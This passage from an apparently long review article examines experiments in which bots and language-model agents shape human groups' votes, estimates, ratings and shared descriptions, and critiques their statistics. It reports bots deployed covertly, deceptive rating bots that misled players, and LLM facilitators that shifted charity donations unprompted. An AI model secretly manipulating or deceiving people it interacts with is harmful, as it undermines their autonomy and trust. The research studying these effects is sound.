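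A party needs 15 of the 24 votes to reach 60%, so it can win only if at least three opponents vote for it. Suppose Ana is in the yellow party. If her poll suggests that purple is ahead, she might switch to purple and earn 50 cents instead of nothing. If it suggests that yellow is ahead, she has reason to keep voting yellow and wait for purple players to switch. When both sides think they are winning, nobody switches and the game ends in deadlock.

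Players knew their poll covered only part of the group, but they had no other information about the rest. The researchers could therefore influence the vote by choosing who appeared in whose poll. They call this "information gerrymandering", after drawing electoral districts so that one party wins many of them narrowly while its opponents win a few by needlessly large margins. In an example from St. Cloud State University's *information gerrymandering*, ten of 18 voters favour orange and each voter sees four others. One arrangement of the links leads two-thirds of the voters to conclude that blue is ahead.

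### Influence assortment and the influence gap

Stewart and colleagues measure a person's exposure to their own side with a number called influence assortment. Let Δ be the share of the players in someone's poll who belong to that person's party. The person's influence assortment, *a*, is

*a* = Δ if Δ is at least ½, and

*a* = −(1 − Δ) if Δ is less than ½.

In a poll of three, a person with three, two, one or no fellow party members has an *a* of 1, 0.67, −0.67 or −1. Going from two to one changes *a* four times as much as going from three to two, because the majority switches to the other party. This reflects an assumption that people are strongly drawn to whichever side leads in their poll.

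The influence gap in favour of a party is the average *a* of its human members minus the average *a* of the other party's human members. Bots are left out because no poll can change a bot's vote. The printed formula gives an evenly split poll a value of ½, but Stewart and colleagues list an assortment of zero for a network in which every poll was evenly split. This inconsistency doesn't affect polls with an odd number of players, which can't split evenly.

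Suppose Ana, Ben and Cho belong to the yellow party, and Dev, Eve and Finn to the purple party. Each person's poll shows the two other members of their own party and one member of the other party. The experimenter then adds a yellow zealot, a bot that always declares support for yellow, and puts it in Finn's place in the polls Dev and Eve see.

| People | Poll before | *a* before | Poll after | *a* after |
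|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, Ben and Cho (yellow) | 2 yellow, 1 purple | 0.67 | 2 yellow, 1 purple | 0.67 |
| Dev and Eve (purple) | 1 yellow, 2 purple | 0.67 | 2 yellow, 1 purple | −0.67 |
| Finn (purple) | 1 yellow, 2 purple | 0.67 | 1 yellow, 2 purple | 0.67 |

The yellow average stays at 0.67, but the purple average falls from 0.67 to −0.22. The gap in yellow's favour therefore rises from 0 to 0.89.

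If the bot had instead replaced the purple player in Ana's and Ben's polls, each of them would have seen three yellow players. The yellow average would have risen to 0.89, and the gap to only 0.22. By this measure, a bot with the same number of viewers is four times as effective among opponents who can be tipped as among supporters.

Finn never sees the bot, but his poll consists of Dev, Eve and one yellow player. If Dev and Eve both switch to yellow, all three votes he sees will be yellow. The influence gap doesn't include this indirect effect because it is calculated from the parties people belong to, not how they currently intend to vote.

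### Six zealots among 24 players

Stewart and colleagues ran 120 games with 2,520 people. In the balanced games, each poll covered three players from each party. The researchers then skewed the polls by rearranging the links between people or by giving some positions to zealot bots. They used each method either to favour one party or to skew the polls equally for both. When they rearranged the links, everybody appeared in the same number of polls, so no individual had more influence than another.

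| Condition | Mean vote share | Games with a winner |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced polls | 48% | 55% |
| Links favour one party, no bots | 57% | 45% |
| Six bots favour one party | 53% | 18% |
| Links expose both parties mainly to their own side, no bots | 51% | 15% |
| Bots on both sides | 50% | 0% |

The vote share is that of the favoured party, or of yellow where the design favoured neither.

The links alone gave the favoured party up to 67% of the vote, and it won significantly more often than its rival (P = 0.02). *Here's what happens when political bubbles collide*, an article in The Conversation by members of the team, puts the party's average share at close to 60%. That matches their model's prediction, but participants in the experiment gave the party 57%.

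With six bots, the favoured party's share was at most 63%. The average shift towards it was statistically significant (P = 0.002), but the increase in how often it won was not (P = 0.2). These tests are one-sided, so they count only a difference in the predicted direction. The bots created about the same influence gap as the rearranged links (0.52 compared with 0.50) but moved fewer votes.

The published totals give a rough estimate of how many games are behind these results. The 120 games of 24 players had 2,880 places, which leaves 360 for bots after counting the human players. That fits six bots in each of 60 games, 40 with bots on one side and 20 with bots on both. If 18% of the 40 games had a winner, about seven were decided, and a split of five wins to two would fit the P value of 0.2.

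The bots had a much clearer effect on whether the group reached a decision at all. The number of games with a winner fell from 11 of 20 balanced games to 7 of 40, a drop that would happen by chance less than one time in a hundred (Fisher's exact test, P ≈ 0.006). This is unsurprising, since each zealot means one fewer player who might concede.

Deadlock lowered earnings even for the side the bots supported. People in balanced games earned an average of 69 cents on top of the fee. With six bots, members of the favoured party would have averaged only 35 cents even if their party had won every decided game. The bots would still suit somebody who prefers deadlock to losing, a preference Stewart and colleagues call a "zero-sum worldview". When both sides had bots, every game ended in deadlock.

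It is harder to show that the bots persuaded anybody. A share of 53% is about 12.7 votes out of 24, or 0.7 more than an even split. If that share includes the bots' own votes, the six bots could have produced the gain just by never switching, provided the people they replaced would have voted for the other party 12% of the time. That is plausible, because winning the game requires some players to switch. The experiment had no condition with the same six bots in neutral positions, which would have separated the effect of their fixed votes from their influence on polls.

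The influence gap may also be less useful for predicting votes in other networks. Stewart and colleagues simulated large networks in which a few players had many more links than the rest. The gap accounted for at least 40% of the variation in vote share, and a favourable gap could let a party half the size of its rival win a majority. *Predicting Voting Outcomes in the Presence of Communities* (Bara, Lev and Turrini, 2022) applied the same model of voters to simulated networks of tight clusters with some links between them. The gap no longer predicted the result when the parties were equal in size. It did when their sizes varied, but less well than a count of each party's initial supporters.

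### Correct answers slipped into a sequence of guesses

When a question has a true answer, bots can make the summary people see of others' answers more accurate. In Jayles, Kim and colleagues (2017), *How social information can improve estimation accuracy in human groups*, people in France and Japan estimated quantities they knew little about, including astronomical and geographical ones. Each person gave a first estimate, saw an average of the last one or three answers from earlier participants, and then gave a second estimate. That second estimate went into the average shown to later participants.

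The average was a geometric mean, which averages orders of magnitude. The geometric mean of 100 and 10,000 is 1,000, while their ordinary average is 5,050. A single wild guess could have dominated an ordinary average.

The researchers secretly inserted 0, 5, 15 or 80 artificial answers into each sequence of 20 people. These "virtual experts" always gave the true value and made up 0%, 20%, 43% or 80% of the sequence. When artificial answers made up 20% of the sequence, the average of three earlier answers that a person saw had a roughly even chance of including at least one. At 43%, the chance was about 80%. An artificial answer could still affect later answers after it dropped out of the average, because the people who had seen it passed on some of its influence.

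Without artificial answers, seeing the average brought people's estimates closer together but did not significantly improve the group's median. This resembles the example of the sweets in the jar, in which most individuals got closer to the truth but the group did not. As the share of artificial answers rose, the median moved towards the true value and the estimates moved even closer together. The experiment in Japan gave similar results.

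People moved a median of 34% of the way towards the average they saw, again measured in orders of magnitude. They moved further when the average was further from their own guess. Those who ignored the average had the best first estimates, probably because they knew something about the subject. But when artificial answers made up at least 40% of the sequence, people who adopted the average ended up more accurate. At 80%, their median error was almost zero.

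Such a bot needs an answer that the group doesn't have, and when the most artificial answers were added, they outnumbered the rest four to one. The result is therefore better evidence of how people use good information than of how little of it a group needs.

### When a wrong answer helped

People tend to underestimate large quantities and move only part of the way towards the average they see, so an exaggerated average could help them more than the truth. Suppose the true answer is 10,000, Ana first guesses 1,000, and she moves 34% of the way towards the average she sees, measured in orders of magnitude.

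| Average shown to Ana | Her second estimate |
|---|---|
| 100 | 460 |
| 10,000 (the true answer) | 2,200 |
| 100,000 | 4,800 |
| 870,000 | 10,000 |

Ana's answer is still far too low after she sees the truth. The average has to be 87 times too high for her to reach the right answer.

The 2017 model had predicted such an effect. Jayles, Escobedo and colleagues (2020) tested the prediction with 180 people and 32 questions in *The impact of incorrect social information on collective wisdom in human groups*. Artificial answers made up 20% or 43% of the answers in a sequence and were wrong by one of eight amounts. On a typical question, they ranged from about an eighth of the true value to about 24 times that value.

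In almost every condition, people's estimates improved after they saw the average. They improved most when the artificial answers were too high. Answers that were somewhat too low could also help, because many people's own guesses were even lower. But when 43% of the sequence consisted of the lowest artificial answers, which were far too low, even people who compromised with the average did not improve significantly.

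According to the researchers' model, artificial answers make the group's median less accurate when they fall below about 30% of the true value, but answers about 2,000 times too large could still improve it, even at the larger dose. The experiment didn't test errors that extreme.

The evidence that overestimates did better than underestimates is stronger than the evidence that they did better than correct answers. The same experiment tested both high and low artificial answers, but it had no condition with correct ones. For that comparison, Jayles and colleagues relied on data from the 2017 experiment and on their model, so differences between the two experiments' questions and participants could have affected the result.

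The 5,760 pairs of estimates were also not all independent, because each answer could influence the next ones in its sequence. Each dose had 128 sequences, spread over the eight amounts of error, and the same 180 people supplied all of them. This may be why the group's accuracy did not differ significantly between 20% and 43%.

To help a group by exaggerating, the bots' designers need to know which way the group is biased. The same bots would make estimates less accurate on a question where people guess too high. In *Crowd control*, Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021) use a related method, selecting which estimates to share to reduce underestimation.

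### One bot and a recommender

On many websites, a program decides which opinions each person sees. It learns from what users have read or liked, so a bot's activity might change what the program recommends to everyone. Pescetelli, Barkoczi and Cebrian (2022), in *Bots influence opinion dynamics without direct human-bot interaction*, explored this idea in a computer simulation. The simulation had no human participants, so the results depend on its assumptions about how people behave.

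The simulation had 100 agents with opinions between 0 and 1, where 0.5 means undecided. At each step, a simple recommender showed every agent the expressed opinion of another, chosen to attract its engagement. Agents engaged more readily with opinions far from 0.5. If an agent with opinion *T* engaged with an expressed opinion *E*, it first toned *E* down to

*O* = 0.5 + 0.2 × (*E* − 0.5),

and then changed its own opinion to

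*TO* / [*TO* + (1 − *T*)(1 − *O*)].

Under this rule, an undecided agent that engages with an opinion of 0.8 moves to 0.56, and an agent at 0.8 that engages with another at 0.8 moves to about 0.84. Agreement therefore makes opinions more extreme, and whole populations eventually drifted towards 0 or 1.

Pescetelli and colleagues added one bot that always expressed an opinion of 0.8. They ran 100 pairs of simulations. Both runs in a pair used the same starting opinions and random numbers, but only one included the bot. The bot moved the average opinion by more than ten percentage points towards its side. Almost every agent's opinion differed between the paired runs, by 11 to 15 points on average, although only about two agents per step engaged with the bot.

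The bot may have produced these averages by tipping a few runs rather than by moving every agent a little in every run. Populations drift to one extreme or the other, so a bot that tipped 12 runs out of 100 from near 0 to near 1 would also shift every agent's average by about 12 points. A single bot could plausibly do that when the population starts out evenly balanced, as it did here.

The recommender engaged only two agents per step, but it operated for 90 of the first 100 steps. That adds up to about 180 engagements, or nearly two per agent, so many of the agents may have met the bot at some point. When the researchers removed it after 40 steps, its effect on final opinions was much smaller.

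The simulation shows that the bot changed what the recommender learned. With the bot present, the recommender treated a difference of opinion as less of an obstacle to engagement. But both versions of the simulation used the recommender, so comparing them can't separate its contribution from ordinary influence between agents. Separating the two would require runs with the bot but with randomly chosen content throughout. Pescetelli and colleagues also note that real recommenders are far more complex and that they tried only one network, in which every agent could see every other.

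### Star ratings when most of the players are bots

Some of the Toulouse researchers behind the estimation experiments also ran a ratings experiment with 185 people, published in 2026. Groups of five players searched a table of 15 by 15 cells, each hiding a value from 0 to 99. In each of 20 rounds, every player opened three cells, added the cells' values to their score and gave each cell zero to five stars. The table then showed everyone which cells had received the largest shares of the stars, but not who had given them.

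Players could open the same cell again in a later round, so a good find stayed useful. Suppose Ana found a cell worth 86. Giving it five stars would lead the others to it, while giving it none would help to hide it. Her rating didn't affect her own score, but pay depended on rank, with €20 for the best of five players, €15 for the second and €10 for the rest, so she had a reason to mislead the others.

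Seventy people played in groups of five humans. The other 115 each played with four bots, believing their partners were the other people in the room. The researchers had modelled the honest and deceptive bots on earlier human players. Honest bots gave better cells more stars, and deceptive bots gave them fewer. The table shows people's average scores as a share of the maximum.

| The other four players | Average score |
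|---|---|
| Four honest bots | 0.56 |
| Four bots that gave every cell the same rating | about 0.43 |
| Four people | 0.40 |
| Four deceptive bots | 0.31 |

Even ratings unrelated to the cells' values helped somewhat, because bots returned to good cells and rated them again, which made those cells stand out. People followed the stars more closely when the stars pointed to good cells, and they settled for lower values when most of the bots were deceptive.

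Honest bots made human deception more common. When the star ratings are reliable, a player can profit from them while giving misleading ratings. This resembles free-riding on generous bots in public-goods games, except that here people could also make the shared information worse. With many deceptive bots, people more often rated honestly or gave every cell similar ratings, perhaps to keep a usable record of what they had found.

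But more helpful bots did not always lead to more deception. The researchers also designed four bots to earn the highest possible score as a group. These bots kept returning to the best cells they had found and rated only cells worth more than 50. People who played with them scored 0.48 and were honest more often than in any other condition.

The evidence on deception comes from small samples. Ten people played with four honest bots and ten with four deceptive ones, so one person changing strategy would move the share by ten percentage points. However, people in the bot conditions played separate games, so they could not influence one another through the ratings.

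The comparison with all-human groups is also limited because participants were not randomly assigned to play with people or bots. The all-human groups played in another laboratory eight months later, and their members were six years younger on average. The gap between 0.40 and the other scores may therefore partly reflect differences between the participants.

Above all, bots made up four of the five players in every mixed group and supplied most of the stars. The experiment therefore can't show how one or two bots would affect a group of people, who would also react to each other. The closest condition had three honest bots and one deceptive one. People in it scored no more than 0.48, so replacing one honest bot with a deceptive one accounted for at least 0.08 of the 0.25 difference in scores between the best and worst mixes of bots.

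## Robots and language models that talk within a group

Most of the bots described so far could influence people only through a colour, a contribution, a vote or a number. A bot that talks can also affect how people talk to one another, and a language-model agent can introduce words and ideas that the group then adopts.

### A robot that admits its mistakes

In the simplest designs, the bot follows a script. In *Vulnerable robots positively shape human conversational dynamics in a human–robot team*, Traeger, Strohkorb Sebo and colleagues (2020) had 51 groups of three people play a tablet game with a small humanoid robot. In each of 30 rounds, every player built a railway track, and the group succeeded only if all four finished. The researchers made each player, including the robot, fail twice. The human players failed because the game gave them no piece of track that fitted.

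In some groups the robot made a "vulnerable" remark after every round. When it had failed, it might say, "Sorry guys, I made the mistake this round." At other times it told a story about its soccer team or a bad joke. In other groups it made neutral remarks, such as saying how many rounds the group had completed, and didn't acknowledge its mistakes. In the remaining groups it said nothing at the end of a round.

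| | Vulnerable remarks | Neutral remarks | Silent robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average talking time per person | 254 s | 124 s | 120 s |
| Talk directed at other people, all groups | 178 min | 83 min | 83 min |
| Talk directed at the robot, all groups | 24 min | 10 min | 6 min |
| Inequality of talking time (0 = equal, 1 = one person does all the talking) | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.25 |

People in groups with the vulnerable robot talked about twice as much as those in groups with the neutral robot (P = 0.001) or the silent one (P = 0.004), and most of the extra talk was between people. These tests account for the similarity of people in the same group. Talk also increased faster during the game than in groups with the neutral robot, mainly because people responded more to each other. It did not increase significantly faster than in groups with the silent robot, so the evidence that the effect grows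 over time is weaker.

People shared the conversation more equally when the robot spoke, even if it only reported the score. With a speaking robot, a person's share of the conversation typically differed from an equal share of one third by about 9 percentage points, compared with 17 for the silent robot. The neutral and silent groups talked for about the same total time, so the amount of talk can't explain this difference.

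The vulnerable robot told stories and jokes as well as admitting mistakes, so the experiment doesn't show that the admissions made people talk more. The researchers also set the failures in advance, so the experiment couldn't show whether the extra talk helped groups perform better. People with the vulnerable robot did describe their groups as more positive and fun.

People can also pick up an assistant's words and use them with each other. In *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2024), teams of three or four solved a problem with a voice assistant. The researchers report that exposure to AI affected the language people used with each other and what they paid attention to, beyond what a shared task would explain. This happened even when people said they didn't trust the AI much.

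### Forty rounds with one figure

*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied whose words a group adopts when people and language-model agents have to agree on a description. The 24 players in each group described a single tangram, an abstract figure made of seven flat pieces, over 40 rounds. In each round, the software paired the players at random. Each partner wrote one English sentence describing the figure, then saw the other's sentence and a similarity score.

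The score determined each player's earnings for the round, from a loss of 1 yuan to a gain of 2. The human players came from Chinese universities and had passed a short test of written English. They knew that some partners might be AI agents, but not how many, if any, were in their group. The agents ran on Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a model that can process images. Their instructions explained the game and the goal of earning as much as possible, but included no strategy.

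The researchers computed the scores with a program that converts each sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Sentences with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. The similarity of two sentences is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 for identical sentences and around 0 for unrelated ones. Consensus strength is the average similarity over all 276 possible pairs of players in the last round, so it measures almost exactly what the game paid people to achieve.

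The table shows the results and the share of those 276 pairs that consist of two people, a person and an agent, or two agents.

| Agents among 24 players | Consensus strength | Change from no agents | Two people | Mixed | Two agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.695 | – | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 (12.5%) | 0.751 | +8.0% | 76% | 23% | 1% |
| 8 (33.3%) | 0.534 | −23.1% | 43% | 46% | 10% |
| 12 (50%) | 0.594 | −14.5% | 24% | 52% | 24% |
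| 18 (75%) | 0.725 | +4.3% | 5% | 39% | 55% |

Chen and colleagues interpret this as showing that a few agents help people agree on a description of their own, a moderate number disrupts agreement, and a large majority restores agreement, but on the agents' description.

The last three columns suggest a simpler explanation for part of the pattern. Suppose people and agents never influenced each other, and similarity was always 0.7 between two people, 0.8 between two agents and 0.4 in a mixed pair. Consensus strength would then be 0.70 without agents, 0.57 with eight or twelve, and 0.64 with eighteen. It would dip and partly recover even if nobody changed their behaviour, because mixed pairs are most common when there are as many agents as people. However, this doesn't explain the rise with three agents, and people and agents did influence each other.

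### Who moved towards whom

To measure that influence, Chen and colleagues averaged the embeddings of the people's first descriptions and, separately, those of the agents' first descriptions. They then calculated how much closer each player had moved to the other group's average by the last round, with distance defined as one minus similarity.

In the group with three agents, the agents moved 0.82 towards the people and the people moved 0.58 towards the agents, but with so few agents this difference was not significant (P = 0.135). Both sides also moved a long way, so the evidence that people led this group is fairly weak. In the groups with 8, 12 and 18 agents, people moved further towards the agents than the agents did towards them.

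The researchers also traced the words that appeared in all of the last five rounds. For each word, they compared how often agents and people had used it in the three rounds after it first appeared, adjusting for the number of each. They report that agents in the group of eight contributed 60.7% of the final words. Because this score already corrects for agents being a minority, equal influence per head would give 50%. A score of 60.7% means that each agent used these words about one and a half times as often as each person did while the words were new.

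They calculated a second score in the same way for clusters of descriptions with similar content, to measure influence over ideas rather than wording. Groups of three or eight agents influenced wording more than ideas, while groups of twelve or eighteen influenced ideas more. With eighteen agents, the second score reached 100%, which means people had not used any of the surviving ideas in the first rounds after those ideas appeared.

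### A shared starting point

The proposed explanation is that agents built on one model have learned from the same data, so they tend to describe the figure in similar ways from the start, while people see many different things in it. Suppose Ben is in the group with eight agents. In ten rounds he will meet three or four of them on average. If those agents all mention triangles, while the people he meets mention a rabbit, a dancer or a boat, he will hear about triangles most often, even though most of his partners are human.

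The agents also changed less than people did. In the first 20 rounds, people moved further towards the group's wording. Later, both settled into their own wording, but people's behaviour still changed more. Unlike the committed minorities in the naming game, these agents had not been told to hold out for a particular choice. They influenced the group because they started with similar wording and changed it slowly. Chen and colleagues call the result a "semantic attractor", a region of meaning towards which the rest of the group drifts.

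According to the printed formula, their measure of how readily players adopt a partner's words compares a player's new sentence with the one the partner wrote in the same round, which the player had not yet seen. It therefore captures movement towards what the group in general was saying, not a response to a particular partner.

Agents in other games have also started out alike. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, agents running on the same model played a naming game with ten possible names. For five of the models, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first twenty meetings. If the agents had chosen at random, only about one meeting in ten would have matched.

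How similar the agents are at the start probably depends on the task. Chen and colleagues chose their figure partly by having the same Qwen model describe each candidate ten times. They kept the figures whose descriptions had an average similarity between 0.65 and 0.70. If the agents behaved in the game as the model did in that test, they began about as similar as the all-human group became after 40 rounds. Agents would start out less similar with a figure that the model describes in more varied ways, and they might also do so if they were built on different models.

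Agents may not need a shared starting point to agree with each other. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) reports that pairs of people and pairs of models both developed conventions for describing things, though the models understood each other poorly at first and agreed only later. Mixed pairs consistently failed to do so, even when the models were prompted to behave more like people. This failure fits the dip at moderate shares of agents, where mixed pairs are most common.

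### Agents that adapt, persist or run on a weaker model

Chen and colleagues tested their explanation by changing the agents' behaviour in groups of eight agents and sixteen people. They told the agents in one group to imitate their partners' wording, and those in another to keep their own wording as stable as possible. The agents in a third group had the standard instructions but ran on a smaller version of the model. The last column of the table shows the agents' influence over ideas divided by their influence over words.

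| Agents | Consensus strength | Influence over ideas relative to words |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.534 | 0.60 |
| Told to imitate partners | No significant change (P = 0.27) | 0.34 |
| Told to keep their own wording | 0.483 | 1.30 |
| Smaller model | 0.725 | 0.46 |

Stubborn agents had more influence over the ideas that survived, but the group agreed less. Agents that imitated their partners had less influence and didn't noticeably help the group agree. Most surprisingly, groups with eight agents running the smaller model apparently did as well as groups with eighteen of the standard agents. Chen and colleagues suggest that the smaller model couldn't keep its descriptions consistent from round to round, so the agents had no steady influence and the people converged among themselves.

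If that is right, a less capable agent can be less disruptive, somewhat like the bots in the colouring game that were useful because they made mistakes. But the two versions of the model may have differed in other ways, such as how they first described the figure.

### From a rabbit to triangles

The groups with three and eighteen agents agreed to a similar degree, but on very different descriptions. The words that survived with three agents included "rabbit" and "sit", while those that survived with eighteen included "triangle", "square" and "asymmetrical". The scores below run from 0 to 1, except concreteness, which runs from 1 to 5.

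| Final descriptions | 3 agents | 18 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Compares the figure to something real | 0.80 | 0.05 |
| Describes it as a whole, not as parts | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Describes an action | 0.39 | 0.00 |
| Uses concrete words | 2.99 | 2.72 |

A larger Qwen model generated the first three scores. These scores could be biased because the agents are also Qwen models, but scores from two other companies' models also showed clear differences in the same direction.

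In the group with eighteen agents, agents wrote three quarters of the descriptions, so the averages partly reflect the mix of writers. But the six people must have changed too. The group's average for comparing the figure to something real was 0.05, so the people's average can't have been above 0.20, even if the agents never made such a comparison.

The geometric description, a list of shapes, takes longer to write than "the rabbit", is harder to remember, and tells a newcomer less about what to look for. People in the group with eighteen agents also reported less agreement with the final description than people in the group with three. Across the groups, people said they were less willing to adopt wording from partners they thought were AI, though apparently not when most players were agents.

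### One group in each condition

The supplement lists 24, 21, 16, 12 and 6 people in the five main conditions, alongside 0, 3, 8, 12 and 18 agents. That makes 24 players in each condition, so each had a single group. The three groups with altered agents contained the other 48 of the 127 people the researchers recruited. The study therefore has eight independent observations, one per group.

The P values come from variation within these groups. The reported statistics for the content of the final descriptions match a test on 120 descriptions from each group (24 players times the last five rounds). The test treats those descriptions as independent, although the players were paid for writing the same thing. It is convincing evidence that these two groups ended up with different descriptions, but not that the number of agents caused the difference, because each number of agents was tried with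 only one set of people and one sequence of meetings.

The same problem affects the comparisons of consensus strength, such as P = 0.001 for the group with three agents. Before averaging, Chen and colleagues adjusted each player's similarity to the others by subtracting that player's own average over the game and adding the group's average. These adjustments cancel out across the group, so they don't change consensus strength, but they do remove lasting differences between players. If the tests used the adjusted scores, the results would look more precise without containing any more information about how groups differ.

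Groups doing this task could easily differ by chance. The word "rabbit" can spread quickly if several people happen to see a rabbit in the first few rounds, but the group may stay divided for much of the game if half see a rabbit and half see a dancer. With only one all-human group, nobody can tell whether 0.695 is typical.

The dip in consensus is more credible than the rise with three agents. Four groups had eight or twelve agents running on the larger model, and all four seem to have ended with less consensus than the other four groups. Four groups chosen in advance would all rank lowest by chance only one time in 70. But the researchers didn't choose these four in advance, and agents in two of them had special instructions. The only evidence that a few agents help is that one group scored 0.056 higher than one other group.

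Suppose consensus strength varies between similar groups with a standard deviation of 0.08. A replication would then need about 32 groups per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of 0.056, but only four or five per condition to detect the fall from 0.695 to 0.534. It should also use several figures, since the agents might have little influence if everyone sees a figure as a rabbit.

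Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the boundaries between the regimes may depend on the model. They still recommend a low share of agents where people should continue to set shared norms themselves, and an intermediate share where a group wants to avoid agreeing too soon. The study had only one group per condition, which is too few to support either recommendation.

### Stories and opinions on a grid

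Two other experiments mixed people and agents in larger networks without giving any agent a special role. Both used a grid of 25 positions. In each round, a new participant at each position read the previous round's texts from the neighbouring positions, chose one and rewrote it. Nobody took part twice, so people influenced one another only through the texts they wrote.

In *The Dynamics of Collective Creativity in Human-AI Social Networks* (Shiiku, Marjieh and colleagues, 2025), all the stories began as a short tale about a man named John who thinks he has lost his key, until he hears his cat playing with it. People mostly kept John, the cat and the key, but GPT-4o soon dropped them, and its stories moved towards the universe and other cosmic themes.

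Independent readers rated the AI-only network's stories 3.57 out of 5 for creativity on average, compared with 2.48 for the human network's and 2.33 for the mixed network's. The AI-only stories started out the most varied but became more alike over 25 rounds, while the mixed network's stories became more varied and ended up the most diverse. Shiiku and colleagues suggest that people preserved parts of the story while the model added new ones.

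Gaubert, Devaux and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies*, used the grid for statements about whether red meat causes cancer and heart disease. Participants had to choose and revise statements so that the group would likely agree with them. After eight rounds, polarization, measured as the variance of opinions scored as −1, 0 or 1, was 0.20 in a network of half people and half agents, 0.45 among people alone, and 0.36 on average among agents alone. It fell in the mixed network because the statements denying the link disappeared.

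Shiiku and colleagues collected 625 contributions from people in the human-only condition, exactly the number that one grid of 25 positions produces over 25 rounds, so they ran only one network of each type. The description game has the same weakness. Their totals also imply that people made 254 contributions to the mixed network and GPT-4o made 371, although the two were supposed to contribute equally.

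Gaubert and colleagues likewise ran the human and mixed networks once each, and they call their results preliminary. But they ran the AI-only network many times, which shows how much identical networks can differ. Their reported effect size for two versions of the agents' instructions implies a standard deviation of about 0.29 between runs, which is larger than the 0.25 difference between the human and mixed networks. Networks with people may vary less, but a difference of this size between two single runs could easily be due to chance.

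Taken at face value, the results show that adding agents reduced agreement midway through the description game, increased it in the opinion network and eventually made stories more varied. The tasks could explain these differences, since players described what they saw in the first, looked for common ground in the second and added their own ideas in the third. With so few networks, it is too early to look for a general rule.

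### Language models that run a discussion

Experiments with small discussion groups provide better evidence because researchers can run hundreds of groups. The agent in these experiments is usually a facilitator that helps the group talk but has no vote.

Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, gave 281 groups of five a "hidden profile" task, in which the best option becomes clear only when people combine what they know. The groups had to choose a city to host a sporting event. With one point added for each good fact and one subtracted for each bad fact, Eldoron scored 6 and Myloria 2. But each person saw only some of the facts, and Myloria scored higher on the facts each person saw.

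In 70 of the groups, GPT-4o posted a message every 90 seconds. It had none of the facts, but it encouraged quiet members to contribute and kept track of the pros and cons. These groups mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups without a facilitator. All five members contributed at least one new fact in 61% of these groups, compared with 39% of groups without one. Human facilitators, who were ordinary participants with the same core instructions, did not significantly increase the number of facts shared.

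The decisions didn't improve. Eldoron was chosen by 23% of groups with GPT-4o, compared with 31% of groups without a facilitator. The 95% confidence interval for this difference runs from about 23 percentage points worse to 6 better, which excludes a large benefit. The main problem was how groups used the facts. If they had added up the points for the facts they mentioned, 63% of the groups with GPT-4o would have chosen Eldoron. Their choices depended more on what they had heard about Myloria, the city everyone initially favoured.

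*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) found a substantial benefit in a similar task, in which 138 groups of three chose among three job candidates. The share of groups that chose the best candidate was 32.6% without a facilitator and 56.5% with one based on GPT-5, whether the facilitator wrote to the whole group or privately to each member (P = 0.009 for both versions combined). The facilitator again had no information about the right answer. It intervened only when another part of the system judged that a message would help, and it could summarise the discussion, prompt a quiet member or argue against an emerging agreement.

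Several differences could account for the better result, but the two experiments can't show which of them mattered. The model was newer, and it could challenge the group's early favourite, which the groups choosing a city had failed to reconsider. The task was also easier to score, because the researchers told people that the best candidate was the one with the most "exceptional" ratings. Both tasks involved 30 facts, but the groups choosing a candidate had to combine them among three people instead of five.

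The measure of success could also exaggerate the improvement in judgement. Córdova and colleagues counted a group as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with a facilitator were much more likely to be unanimous about any candidate. Some of the gain could therefore have come from persuading the third member in groups where two already had the right answer. That is still useful when a group must agree, but it is not the same as finding an answer that no member had.

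When there is no right answer, an LLM facilitator can influence the decision without making people agree more. In Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, groups of three discussed how to divide real donations among charities. In the second of two experiments, 225 groups each held one discussion without the facilitator and one with each of two versions of it. Neither version significantly increased agreement, which was already high. But the Global Fund for Women received 5.5 percentage points less with one version, and 3.8 less with the other, than without the facilitator.

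Nobody had instructed the facilitators to favour any charity. From the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues conclude that the facilitators often made a participant's unusual proposal seem more legitimate by repeating it in a summary. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and nine charities with two facilitators gave them 18 chances to find a shift. P values below 0.001 would remain significant after a correction for 18 comparisons. They would be less convincing if the test treated the three members of each group as independent, since people's allocations become more alike after a discussion.

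A facilitator can also take up much of the conversation. In the first experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote an average of 539 words per discussion, or 82% of the text, while the three people together wrote 116. Participants in the second experiment preferred having a facilitator and often said it made the discussion more inclusive, but the number of messages from each person was no more equal than before.

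Agents can add arguments to a discussion more reliably than they can even out participation. *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions* (Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi, 2025) reports two experiments in which groups of four or five people discussed AI in healthcare for ten minutes. In some groups, a bot introduced an argument that nobody had mentioned, and did so three times. These groups mentioned 0.8 to 2 more arguments on average than groups without the bot, which typically mentioned about 15. The increase could consist entirely of people responding to the bot's three arguments. The bot didn't make participation more equal, and in the second experiment it left people feeling they had less opportunity to take part.

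Having an agent speak for a dissenter can backfire. In *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) formed 24 groups, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" member who was in the minority. When an agent regularly raised its own counterarguments, the atmosphere improved and people were more satisfied. In another condition, the junior member could also send the agent a private message, which it rephrased and posted as its own opinion. Junior members then participated more, but they felt less safe expressing themselves and were less satisfied. Because each group had one junior member, this finding is based on at most 24 people.

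Studies of pressure from several agents usually involve one person at a time. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024), 94 people each discussed two social topics with one, three or five agents, and several agents were more likely than one to change a person's opinion. *Multi-Agent Consensus as a Cognitive Bias Trigger in Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used three agents that either all opposed the person, included one dissenter throughout, or gradually changed sides. These designs can measure conformity, but the person has no human allies. In a group with several people, one person's resistance could encourage others to resist too.

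## Whether it matters that people know about the bots

Most of the experimenters hid their bots. If the bots' effects depend on secrecy, they might disappear on a platform that has to disclose its bots.

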